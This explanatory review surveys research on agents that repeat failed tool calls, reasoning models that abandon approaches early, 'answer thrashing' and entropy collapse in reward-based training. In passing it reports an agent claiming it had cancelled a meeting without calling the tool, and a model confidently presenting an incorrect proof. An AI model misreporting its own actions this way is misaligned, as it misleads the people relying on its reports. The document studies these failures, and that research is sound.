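A tool-using agent works in a loop. The model writes an action, usually a tool call, which is a line of text such as `find_contact(name='Dana Bergmann')`. The harness runs the call, adds the call and its result to the transcript, and sends the transcript back to the model. If the call fails, the model's next input contains the exact text of the failed call, followed by an error message. ReAct, a method from 2022, introduced this pattern, and most agent software still uses it.

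### How often agents repeat themselves

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what models do when an agent is already stuck. They ran agents on WebArena, a set of simulated websites, and searched the records for repeated actions that had achieved nothing. They then gave a range of models the agent's input as it stood after three or six repetitions and asked for the next action.

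In one case, an agent looking for an old order clicked three times on a link that did not exist. It first wrote that it was going to page 2, then that it was going back to page 1, then that it was going to page 2 again. Someone who read only this reasoning would think the agent kept changing its approach.

Among the models that completed the test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeated the action again least often, in 23% of cases, and Llama 3.1 70B most often, in 59%. GPT-4o did so in about a third of cases. Size made little difference within the Qwen2.5 family, where the rates were 35%, 33% and 31% for models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. These figures do not show how often agents get stuck in ordinary use, because the researchers picked situations in which an agent was already repeating itself. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

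*ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found repetition in a newer model that chose all its own actions. Its tasks have hidden rules. In one, the agent has to turn on every light in a network, but each light responds only if certain others are on or off, and a failed attempt returns only a generic message. The researchers read 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 13 of them (28%), the model kept repeating invalid actions despite explicit negative feedback. In 38, it settled too early on a poor strategy. Some runs had both problems.

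Models that looped more also succeeded less, but the loops may not have caused the failures. An agent that cannot work out the rules may repeat itself because it has nothing better to try. When Xu and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro Preview the rules, its success rate on the light puzzles rose from 44% to 100%. To find out whether the transcript itself encourages repetition, researchers have to change the transcript while keeping the model and the task the same.

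### Corrective gain

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) ran this kind of test on six small language models in a simulated office with twelve tools for files, contacts, messages and similar tasks. Gumaan took correct calls and broke them in fixed ways, such as misspelling the tool's name or writing "September 19, 2026" where the tool expected 2026-09-19, so all the models faced the same kinds of mistake. A program then calculated the probability each model assigned to the failed call before and after the failure was added to the transcript.

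Gumaan calls the difference the corrective gain:

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C + a + error)

Here a is the failed call, C is the transcript before the attempt, and π(a | C) is the probability that the model writes exactly that call next. G is positive if recording the failure made a repeat less likely, as the designer intends, and negative if it made a repeat more likely. The logarithms are natural, so their unit is the nat, and a change of one nat multiplies or divides the probability by about 2.7.

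The gain was negative for all six models and averaged −17.38 nats. A shift of that size multiplies a probability by about 35 million, but the probability of any exact line of text can be so tiny that the line remains unlikely even after the shift. For example, a probability of one in a billion would rise to 3.5%. The average shift per token (a word or part of a word) in the call was about 1.03 nats, a factor of 2.8.

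Gumaan also gives two measures that are easier to interpret. The first, the repeat probability, is the failed call's share of the total probability of four candidates: the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls. Its average rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the failure. The second is how often the model would write exactly the same call under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. (The greedy rule in bandit problems is different because it chooses by past reward.) This rate rose from 0% to 19%.

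| Model | Parameters | Corrective gain (nats) | Repeat probability, before and after | Exact repeats after the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.14 billion | −23.92 | 0.14 → 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | 0.36 billion | −18.62 | 0.12 → 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.49 billion | −13.91 | 0.01 → 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.60 billion | −21.50 | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | −12.41 | 0.01 → 0.25 | 0% |
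| SmolLM2-1.7B | 1.71 billion | −13.91 | 0.05 → 0.48 | 27% |

Nearly all the exact repeats came from the SmolLM2 family. Qwen3-0.6B had the second most negative gain but no exact repeats, so a strongly negative gain doesn't by itself mean an agent will get stuck.

### The copied call and the error message

Recording a failure adds both the text of the call and the news that it failed. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral message, "Call recorded.", which gives no hint of the result:

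effect of the copied call = log π(a | C + a + neutral message) − log π(a | C)

effect of the error = log π(a | C + a + error) − log π(a | C + a + neutral message)

Adding the two cancels the terms with the neutral message and gives −G. On average, the copied call accounted for 14.50 nats, or 83% of the total. The error message added 2.84 nats, so it made a repeat slightly more likely still. Gumaan suggests this is because an error message often names the tool and the argument again.

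In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs using error messages from the Python interpreter. The gain was again about −1 nat per token, but here the error message made a repeat slightly less likely. The models could apparently learn something from the message, but the copied program had a much larger effect. This resembles the smallest Gemma 2 model's copying in the bandit tests.

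The failed call became more probable by 17.38 nats and the corrected call by only 4.30, although the two usually differ by a single name or value, so copying does not simply make all similar text more likely. In another check, on two of the models, replacing the failed call in the transcript with a different wrong call that also failed made the original call 13.71 nats less probable. Most of the effect therefore depends on which call the transcript contains.

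Rewording the error message had no measurable effect on how likely the model was to repeat the call, even when the new version named the argument the model should have used. Quoting the failed call inside the error message, as Python often does, made a repeat 0.71 nats more likely. Compared with one failure, a repeat was 3.33 nats more likely after the transcript showed the same call failing twice, and 4.03 nats more likely after three failures. Each repeat makes another more likely, so a single mistake can grow into a loop.

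### Four remedies

Gumaan compared four ways to break the loop:

- **Instruction.** The prompt tells the model not to repeat a call that has already failed.
- **Deletion.** The harness removes the failed call and its error message from the transcript, and the model tries again.
- **Description.** The harness replaces the failed call with a short note, for instance that a call to `find_contact` failed because it did not recognise an argument's name.
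- **Ban.** The harness leaves the transcript alone but prevents the model from writing the failed call again. It blocks only the last token of the call, and only if the model has already written everything before it. Blocking the first token would also rule out the corrected call, which often begins in the same way.

The instruction barely changed the probability of a repeat, while the description removed 76% of the increase. A bare note that an attempt had failed, with no reason given, worked at least as well as the description. This supports the idea that the benefit came from removing the call's text.

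Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, choose its own calls on 24 office tasks, with greedy decoding and at most six steps per task. In the table, a repeat is a failed action that exactly matches an earlier failed action in the same run. A run counts as ending in a loop if the model used all its steps and made at least one repeat.

| Harness | Tasks solved | Failed actions that were repeats | Runs that ended in a loop |
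|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transcript | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Instruction | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Deletion | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Ban | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Description and ban | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Less repetition did not bring more success. With the ban, the model repeated far fewer failed actions but solved 10 of the 24 tasks, the same number as with the standard transcript. With the description, it solved 8. It solved the most tasks, 14, with the instruction, which did not clearly reduce repetition. The repeat rate in the table was lower, but on matched tasks the 95% interval for the change ran from a fall of 44 percentage points to a rise of 12. Gumaan's interval for the gain in success excludes zero, but the gain is only four tasks, and the study does not identify its cause.

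One task shows why stopping the repeats may not help. The model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the answer in a file. It converted the distance correctly but entered the value as `str(54.6806)`, a code expression that the tool rejected. With the standard transcript, it made this call five times. Under the ban, it kept the call and added fragments of the error message as an extra argument. Each version counted as new, so the repeat rate for that run was zero even though the model was still using the same failed approach.

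With the instruction, the model switched to other calls on this task, but they were no better. It tried to read a file that did not exist, then tried to delete it. Gumaan warns that an agent that keeps trying new actions after failing may do more damage than one that is stuck.

Many failures were unrelated to repetition. In 18% of its actions, the model wrote prose where the harness required a tool call. For instance, it wrote that it had cancelled a meeting without calling the tool that cancels meetings.

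### When to clear the context

Deletion was the worst remedy for repetition because it restored the input that had produced the mistake, and under greedy decoding the same input always produces the same output. In a run of six actions, at most five (83%) can repeat an earlier failed call, so a repeat rate of 80% is close to the maximum.

This seems to contradict Zhanfu Yang's *Why Retrying Fails* (2026), which recommends clearing the context before a retry. According to Gumaan's summary, Yang found that, in results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the error rate was 7.1 times as high when a failed attempt remained in the context. A forecast that treated the attempts as independent overestimated the chance of at least one success in three tries by 17.4 percentage points.

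Both findings can be right, because clearing the context removes the copied mistake but doesn't give the model a different call to try. If the harness samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, a retry can produce a different call. A model that writes the right call 30% of the time has a 66% chance of writing it at least once in three independent attempts. With greedy decoding, all three attempts are identical, so they all fail if the first one does. Gumaan accepts that the deletion result is specific to deterministic decoding, and did not test random sampling.

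Gumaan concludes that a deterministic agent can avoid repeating a failed call only if the context after the failure differs from the context before it by more than the addition of the failed action. A description of the failure meets this condition and keeps the diagnosis. LaMer's Sokoban results also favor descriptions, since they were better with reflections alone than with the raw record alone. But a description can leave out too much, because a model may need to see the value it wrote to notice what was wrong with it.

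### How far the results reach

Gumaan, the study's only author, designed the office environment, its error messages and the artificial mistakes. The Python test is a useful check because its error messages came from real software, but the comparison of remedies in free runs used one very small model, 24 tasks and greedy decoding.

The largest model in the study has 1.7 billion parameters. Within the SmolLM2 family, the effect shrank as the models grew, mainly because the larger ones copied less. A straight-line fit of the gain against the logarithm of model size reaches zero at 37.6 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time shifts that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan therefore rejects the fit as a prediction.

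Both Zhang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues found repetition in much larger models. It could have the same cause, but neither group separated the effect of the copied action from that of the error message. A larger model might also repeat itself because it has misunderstood the task or lost track of earlier results.

### The lockbox

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, studied loops by changing what the model learned about the results of its actions. They used a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts called joints. Each joint has two positions, and whether it can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent doesn't know these dependencies and has to move one particular joint within 20 steps.

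In the physical version, OpenAI's o1 model chose which joint to move and a robot arm carried out the choice. The model received camera images, images with depth information, or an exact description of every joint's position. It solved eight of ten trials in each condition, but took up to 11 steps with plain images and up to 15 with exact descriptions. The higher maximum with exact descriptions was surprising, because o1 misread the result of its action only 5% of the time with them, compared with about 22% with plain images. With ten trials per condition, the difference in steps could be due to chance.

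To test whether such errors could help, the researchers gave GPT-4o a simulated lockbox and sometimes reported the opposite of what its action had done, without changing the joint's real position. With accurate reports, GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials. When 40% of reports were false, it succeeded in roughly 66%, about 2.85 times as often. Its success rate fell again when more of the reports were false. The researchers ran 30 trials at each rate of false reports.

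Zenkri and Brock counted a loop whenever a sequence of at least three actions occurred more than once in a trial. About 80% of trials contained a loop when the reports were accurate, and this figure was about 26% lower at the noise level with the highest success rate. They suggest that false reports interrupt loops. If a joint fails to move, an accurate report gives the same position as before, so the model gets little new information to prompt a different action.

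Zenkri and Brock present this only as a candidate mechanism, because loops are only correlated with failure. Part of the correlation could come from trial length. A trial ends when the agent succeeds, so a quick success leaves fewer steps in which a sequence can recur. They also note that their models are no longer state of the art.

A model that does better when four reports in ten are false was probably making poor use of accurate ones. The noise may have helped by making the agent try something else, as the random choices in epsilon-greedy do. The result doesn't justify giving agents false information, because a harness could supply that variation in other ways, such as sampling the model's next action at random or pointing out which actions it has already tried.

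### Cycling without a faulty reward

An agent that repeats a failed call gains nothing by it, unlike the boat in CoastRunners, which circled because each lap earned more points. In Gumaan's free runs, the model's weights were fixed, it received no reward, and the tasks and the test for success were the same under every harness. Changes to the transcript and the decoding alone moved the repeat rate between 7% and 80%, so this kind of cycling can happen without a faulty reward.

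These experiments can't rule out that earlier training contributed to the models' tendency to copy. Training a model with a penalty for repeating failed calls might reduce that tendency, but success would not prove that a bad reward had caused the loop.

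## Reasoning models that switch lines of thought too often

Reasoning models, language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, can give up on an approach too early. An agent that keeps repeating a failed call has the opposite problem. On a hard mathematics problem, a reasoning model may start with a workable approach, drop it after a few hundred words, drop the next one too, and end with a guess. Unless it is using tools, it gets no error message or score while it writes, so it can judge an approach only by its own reasoning.

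Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) named this frequent switching "underthinking" in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. The responses are often very long, but the model doesn't take a promising idea far enough to reach a solution.

### How researchers find a switch

In this research, a "thought" is a stretch of reasoning that follows one approach. On one problem, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview went through 25 thoughts, moving between algebra, geometry and optimisation.

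To divide responses into thoughts, Wang and colleagues read some of QwQ's output and collected expressions that signal a change of direction, such as "alternatively". They then had another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, find these expressions in every response and judge whether each one marked a change of approach or was only a habit of style. This method misses any switch that QwQ makes without such an expression, and it relies on a language model to tell a switch from a small variation.

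### More switches in wrong answers

Wang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and an earlier preview of DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics from MATH500 and AIME, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. On average, the models' wrong answers contained 225% more tokens than their right ones and 418% more switches between lines of thought. Two conventional language models showed no significant difference in length between right and wrong answers on AIME 2024.

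A model might switch more in wrong answers because it abandons good ideas, or because it never understands the problem and tries one bad idea after another. To separate these explanations, the researchers used two models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output to judge each thought. Each judge saw the problem and the correct answer, and rated its confidence that the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as sound if at least one judge gave it the top rating. By this test, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one sound thought, and many of the first few thoughts were sound.

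However, the judges made mistakes. On 90 final thoughts whose correctness was known, they recognised 82.9% of the correct ones and 81.8% of the incorrect ones, so they accepted about 18% of incorrect thoughts as correct. If their errors were independent, they would accept at least one thought in a response with six incorrect thoughts 70% of the time. Wrong responses often contain many more than six thoughts, so the reported 70% figure is weak evidence that the models had found and abandoned a good approach.

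### The underthinking score

Wang and colleagues used these judgements to calculate an underthinking score:

UT = (1/N) × [(1 − S₁/T₁) + (1 − S₂/T₂) + … + (1 − S_N/T_N)]

Here N is the number of wrong responses, T is each response's length in tokens, and S is the number of tokens up to the end of its first sound thought. If a response has no sound thought, S equals T and the response adds nothing to the score.

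Suppose a model gives three wrong responses. The first is 1,000 tokens long, and its first sound thought ends at token 200, so it contributes 0.8. The second is 2,000 tokens long, and its first sound thought ends at token 1,500, so it contributes 0.25. The third has no sound thought and contributes 0. The score is the average, 1.05 / 3 = 0.35, or 35%. In the example with 25 thoughts, the first thought was sound and ended at token 411 of 7,681, so that response scores 94.6%.

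The underthinking score ignores right answers, so a more accurate model can have a worse score. On the hardest MATH500 problems, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.5% correctly and scored 65.4% for underthinking, while QwQ answered 84.3% correctly and scored 58.2%. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1's underthinking score was 37.0%, compared with 65.0% for QwQ. But that test has 30 problems and DeepSeek-R1 got 73.3% right, so its score is based on about eight wrong answers. Judges' errors can also distort the score, because if they wrongly accept an early thought, almost the whole response counts as wasted.

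### A penalty on switching

Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce switching without retraining the model. A language model gives each possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Their thought switching penalty, TIP, subtracts a fixed amount α from the logits of words such as "alternatively", but only during the first β tokens of each thought.

They chose α = 3 and β = 600 using AIME problems from 2022 and 2023. With α = 3, a switching word that had a 30% chance of coming next has a chance of about 2%. These are the results, averaged over 32 responses per problem:

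| Model and problems | Accuracy, without and with TIP | Switching words per response, without and with TIP |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, hardest MATH500 | 83.1% → 83.7% | 12.6 → 5.7 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% → 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

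Accuracy rose in every row, but larger drops in switching did not always bring larger gains. QwQ used 65% fewer switching words on GPQA Diamond and gained 1.5 points, but on AIME 2024 it used 14% fewer and gained 5.8 points. The timing of a switch may matter more than the number of switches, since the penalty applies only near the start of a thought.

Telling DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway reduced the number of switching words only from 13.8 to 12.0, and accuracy slipped to 72.4%. Gumaan's instruction not to repeat a failed call also had little effect on what the model wrote.

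A method called Laconic Decoding, which doesn't change how the model reasons, often helped more than the penalty. It generates several responses and keeps the shortest. With four responses per problem, it raised QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.4% to 47.0%, and combining it with the penalty gave 50.3%. This requires generating four times as many responses. The method works because wrong answers tend to be longer, regardless of why they are long.

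### Deciding when a switch is premature

The penalty discourages every early switch, including a move away from a dead end, but persistence can also be a mistake. The AI company Anthropic describes an example in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which the model was asked to prove an inequality that could not be proved as stated. The model settled on a trivial special case, went over that approach 56 times and then confidently presented an incorrect proof. A better method would discourage a switch only when the current thought is worth pursuing.

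*SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to decide whether to allow a switch. When the reasoning model writes a phrase such as "alternatively", the second model, a process reward model trained to grade the steps of a solution, scores the thought that has just ended. If the score is above 0.7, the software deletes the text after that thought and inserts a prompt to explore the idea further, up to three times per problem. Otherwise, the switch stands.

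On AIME 2024, the smallest model tested, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, got 28.9% right on its own, 31.3% with TIP and 40.0% with SmartSwitch. Inserting the prompt selectively seemed essential. On AIME 2025, SmartSwitch raised the same model's accuracy from 20.0% to 36.7%, whereas inserting the prompt at every switch, up to the same limit of three, lowered it to 18.9%.

But the results are suspiciously sensitive to the exact threshold. On AIME 2024, all five models did best at 0.70, the value that Zhang and colleagues used. At 0.69 or 0.71, their accuracy was 7 to 23 points lower, and three of the five did worse than with no intervention. The paper also describes its scores as averages of 32 runs, yet all ten of its main AIME results for SmartSwitch equal a whole number of problems out of 30, which is always true of a single run but rarely of an average. The gains on AIME 2025 were also large, but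 SmartSwitch's advantage over TIP needs an independent test.

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the reasoning model finish the abandoned thought. One method of detecting switches looks for marker phrases, and the other looks for high entropy on both sides of a paragraph break, meaning that the model was unsure what to write next. The entropy method can find unmarked switches, such as a move from a general argument about angles to a calculation with coordinates.

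For each thought, the model receives only the problem and that thought. The software almost completely prevents it from writing words such as "wait", "but" and "however", so it has to continue that line of thought until it answers. If the answer is right, the thought counts as promising. This is a more direct test than asking a judge, although on an easy problem the model might reach the right answer whatever the thought contained.

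Peng and colleagues then train the model to prefer the completed thought to the text that originally followed it. They tested the result on two sets of competition mathematics, one of school arithmetic problems and one of programming problems. These are the average accuracies, with the change in response length in brackets:

| Model | Untreated | TIP | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 55.4% | 55.9% (−1.3%) | 57.3% (−30.0%) |
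| Qwen3-8B | 80.2% | 82.0% (−1.2%) | 84.2% (−34.5%) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 79.7% | 80.9% (−0.1%) | 82.0% (−19.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.9% | 84.9% (+0.8%) | 87.8% (−20.4%) |

SteadyThought's clearest advantage is that it made responses much shorter without reducing accuracy. The gains in accuracy are smaller and less certain. On AIME 2024, for instance, Qwen3-8B improved from 62.1% to 64.6%, or six more correct answers out of 240. Most of the model's average gain came from the programming problems, where SteadyThought added 11.4 points, but the plain penalty also added 9.3.

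This training did not make the models worse at abandoning a bad approach. Peng and colleagues tested this by making models continue from a first thought that another model had judged wrong. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 23.5% of the time before training and 26.6% afterwards. For the smallest model, the rate rose from 13.2% to 20.3%. Responses to Chinese problems also became shorter, although the training used only English, which suggests that the models had learned more than to avoid certain English words.

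### Do the switches cause the errors?

Harder problems could cause both more switching and more errors. Wang and colleagues found that the number of thoughts rises with the difficulty of MATH500 problems, and Zhang and colleagues found the same for very short thoughts. The figures of 225% and 418% come from pooling responses to different problems, so comparing right and wrong answers partly means comparing easy problems with hard ones. A fairer test would check whether, among many responses to the same problem, the wrong ones contain more switches.

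Length itself is another possible cause. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes a theory in which errors accumulate at a rate that depends on the difficulty of each step. If every step has a 2% chance of a fatal error, a 20-step solution has a 67% chance of avoiding one and a 60-step solution only 30%, even if the model never changes its approach. The paper's own explanation is a limit on the model's attention, the mechanism through which it draws on earlier text.

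Correlations can't settle whether premature switching causes errors, but experiments that change the amount of switching can help. TIP is the cleanest of these because it changes only the probability of certain words. Judging by the gains in Wang and colleagues' table, it eliminated about 4% to 9% of wrong answers, far less than the 70% that supposedly contained a sound thought. When Peng and colleagues tested TIP again, the average gains ranged from almost nothing to 1.75 points, and on AIME 2024 it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 3.8 points. Premature switching therefore seems to cause some errors, but probably a small share. A better-aimed penalty might prevent more of them.

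SmartSwitch and SteadyThought also intervene, but they change more than switching. SmartSwitch adds the judgement of another model, which is larger than the smallest model it guides. SteadyThought trains the model on correct completions that are usually much shorter than the text they replace, so the model may also learn to be brief or to solve problems better. SteadyThought raised the smallest model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 27.5% to 30.8%, and brevity alone does not explain this improvement. When Peng and colleagues instead trained the same model to imitate correct continuations, its responses became about as short, but its accuracy fell to 22.9%.

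*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines responses at successive points in the reasoning and reports that models often reach a correct answer early but end with a wrong one. Difficulty alone can't explain these failures, because the model had already solved the problem. The paper attributes them mainly to logical errors and, in tasks with images, to misreading the image. These errors can occur without any change of approach, so the failures are not necessarily cases of underthinking.

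### A reward for the final answer

Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. If the reward depends only on the final answer, it gives no information about which switches helped. When a model tries four approaches and the last one works, a method such as GRPO reinforces the whole response, including the first two switches, which may have been pointless. If the model instead abandons a sound approach and ends with a wrong answer, training makes both the good start and the decision to leave it less likely.

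Such a reward also does not penalise length. An extra switch can lower the reward only if the model runs out of space or loses track of a good idea, and sometimes it leads to the right answer. Over many problems, training could therefore favour frequent switching even though much of it is useless.

This explanation is an inference, because none of these studies tests it. Wang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues changed how trained models generate text, and Peng and colleagues trained existing models further. A test would train copies of the same model with different rewards and compare how often they switch lines of thought. The R1-Distill models also complicate the explanation. They underthink too, although they learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's responses, so a model can pick up the habit without being rewarded for it directly.

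SteadyThought compares staying with switching at the point where the model made the choice, which provides information that a final reward lacks. A model might already have some of this information. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites research in which a model's internal activity contained signals about whether its answer was correct, but the model did not reliably use them to check its work early.

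### Answer thrashing

Some models have moved back and forth between two answers after completing the calculation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing" and reports cases during training. In the published example, the model had to find the area of a triangle. It repeatedly calculated 24, the correct answer, but kept writing 48. It complained that it was doing this by accident, and at one point suggested that a demon had possessed it. In its final response, it derived 24 in one line and gave 48 as the answer in the next.

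Anthropic states that this problem had an incorrect label, so training rewarded the model more for the wrong answer, 48, than for the correct one, 24. Anthropic often saw thrashing on problems with incorrect labels, and says the faulty reward seems to have created a conflict between an answer the model had learned in training and its correct reasoning at the time.

Anthropic also looked for this conflict inside the model. It traced the answer 48 to an internal feature that promotes writing "48" and was already active as the model read the problem. A second tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, produced a statement that the standard answer was 48. Both results support the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. But they come from one response, and Anthropic does not report retraining the model with the correct label to see whether the thrashing stopped.

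The label was a proxy for the correct answer, but here it was wrong, so the reward favoured the model's answer of 48. Discouraging switches, as TIP does, would probably not help, because the model had already finished the right calculation. The designer would have to correct the label and might also have to undo what the model had learned from it.

In the Claude Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in roughly 0.01% of transcripts, and about 70% less often in that model's training than in Opus 4.6's. If the 0.01% refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about 0.03%. Anthropic did not see this kind of behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and does not expect it at an appreciable rate in real use of either model. When Mythos Preview thrashed, it usually recovered and gave the correct output, but it sometimes gave up and returned an empty answer.

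The Mythos Preview card also revises the explanation for thrashing. Anthropic found that incorrect labels are not always the cause, because the model also thrashed over things such as variable names in code. It now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause the problem. Rewarding a wrong answer can make a model memorise such a sequence, but correcting every label would not prevent all thrashing.

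## Training on right answers and the loss of alternative strategies

Training a model on rewards for its final answers changes how often it uses each approach. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares each answer with a known solution, or runs code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Developers can train on thousands of problems this way without paying people to judge the answers. RLVR usually makes a model more accurate on a single attempt, but it can also make the model's attempts more alike, which leaves it with fewer alternatives when its usual approach fails.

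### One round of GRPO

RLVR often uses GRPO, the algorithm that Çağatan and Zhao applied to the gridworlds. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and one round works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, for instance eight, picking each token at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program checks each answer and assigns the reward.
3. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average:

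   advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

4. The algorithm makes every token in answers with a positive advantage more probable, and every token in answers with a negative advantage less probable.

If two of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.25, and each right answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If seven are right, each right answer has an advantage of 0.38. A right answer therefore counts for more on a problem that the model usually fails.

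Another rule, called clipping, removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion (often 20%) before the model writes new answers.

If all eight answers fail, every reward equals the average, so all the advantages are zero and the weights don't change. The same happens if all eight succeed. When a model solves a problem on 2% of attempts, 85% of its groups fail completely, so it rarely learns from the problems where it most needs to improve. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, samples extra problems and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong, as *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explains. This avoids wasted updates but still provides no signal on a problem the model never solves.

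*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a run that seems to have become trapped in this way. Within 400 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% and stayed near zero. Its responses ran on until they reached the length limit, so hardly any contained a final answer to check. Most updates around that time had no differences in reward for the model to learn from.

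### How a common strategy crowds out a rare one

Training of this kind can favour one strategy over another even when both work equally well. Suppose a model uses strategy A on 60% of its attempts at a problem and strategy B on 30%, both always succeed, and the other 10% of attempts fail. Every right answer has the same advantage, but twice as many use A, so training reinforces A twice as much in total. In a simple model with one logit per strategy, A's logit rises twice as fast as B's, and A becomes more than twice as common as B. Once every attempt in each group succeeds, training on this problem stops, and nothing restores the original balance.

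If B also fails more often than A, training keeps moving the model towards A. As B becomes rarer, the algorithm gets less data about it. A strategy that the model uses on 2% of attempts is missing from 85% of groups of eight attempts, and it loses probability whenever training makes the other strategies more likely.

### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually track this narrowing through the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over its answers. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, including GRPO. Entropy fell towards zero in every case. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, it had fallen by 73%, and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. The two quantities fitted a simple formula:

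R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is performance on validation problems, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. The formula predicts that performance reaches its limit of b − a when entropy falls to zero and the model becomes fully predictable. But it describes runs without measures to preserve entropy, and doesn't show that keeping entropy high would improve performance.

Cui and colleagues explain the fall by the relation between an action's probability and its advantage. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the approximation as

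change in entropy ≈ −η × Cov(log p, p × A)

where p is an action's probability, A its advantage and η the learning rate. If likely actions tend to earn above-average rewards, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Rewarding an unlikely action can raise it.

In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated whether each token's update would raise or lower entropy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and found that the updates lowering entropy consistently outweighed those raising it. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply in the first 50 steps and soon approached zero.

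Clipping can also reduce entropy, whatever the reward. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that when the same model was trained with random rewards, which carry no information about the answers, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) attributes the fall to the upper clipping limit. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before clipping takes effect, while a token at 90% never reaches its limit because that would be 108%.

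But entropy can also collapse without clipping. Xu and colleagues tested a version of GRPO that makes only one update per batch of answers, so clipping never applies. Its entropy collapsed almost as fast as with clipping.

### Remedies for entropy collapse

Xu and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their method, OPEFO, strengthens the updates that raise entropy and weakens those that lower it so that the two balance. If the downward updates are three times as large in total, OPEFO multiplies them by 0.5 and the upward ones by 1.5. Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, which Cui and colleagues developed, restrain the small share of token updates that reduce entropy most.

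The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, followed by pass@32 on AIME 2024. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds.

| Training | Average accuracy | Pass@32, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Bonus for high entropy | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Upper clipping limit raised from 20% to 28% | 49.8% | 57.7% |
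| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

More entropy did not reliably help the models find a right answer in 32 attempts (pass@32). With the entropy bonus, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and pass@32 was the worst in the table. GRPO with one update per batch had the second-best pass@32 even though its entropy collapsed. OPEFO's lead over it on AIME 2024 is 1.1 points, or a third of one problem. The entropy bonus's figures may also be unreliable, because Xu and colleagues report a lower pass@16 than pass@8 for it, which is impossible if both come from the same set of answers.

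The benefit of these methods may depend on model size. The *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, software that implements Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that accuracy suffers when entropy is very low or very high. A model with very high entropy produces such random output that it seldom reaches a right answer to learn from.

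*Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in an agent trained to do web research with 75 or more tool calls per task. When entropy collapsed, the agent increasingly repeated a narrow set of research behaviours, and its reward stopped rising. Losing variety can be especially harmful in such long tasks, because an early choice of what to search for affects everything the agent sees later.

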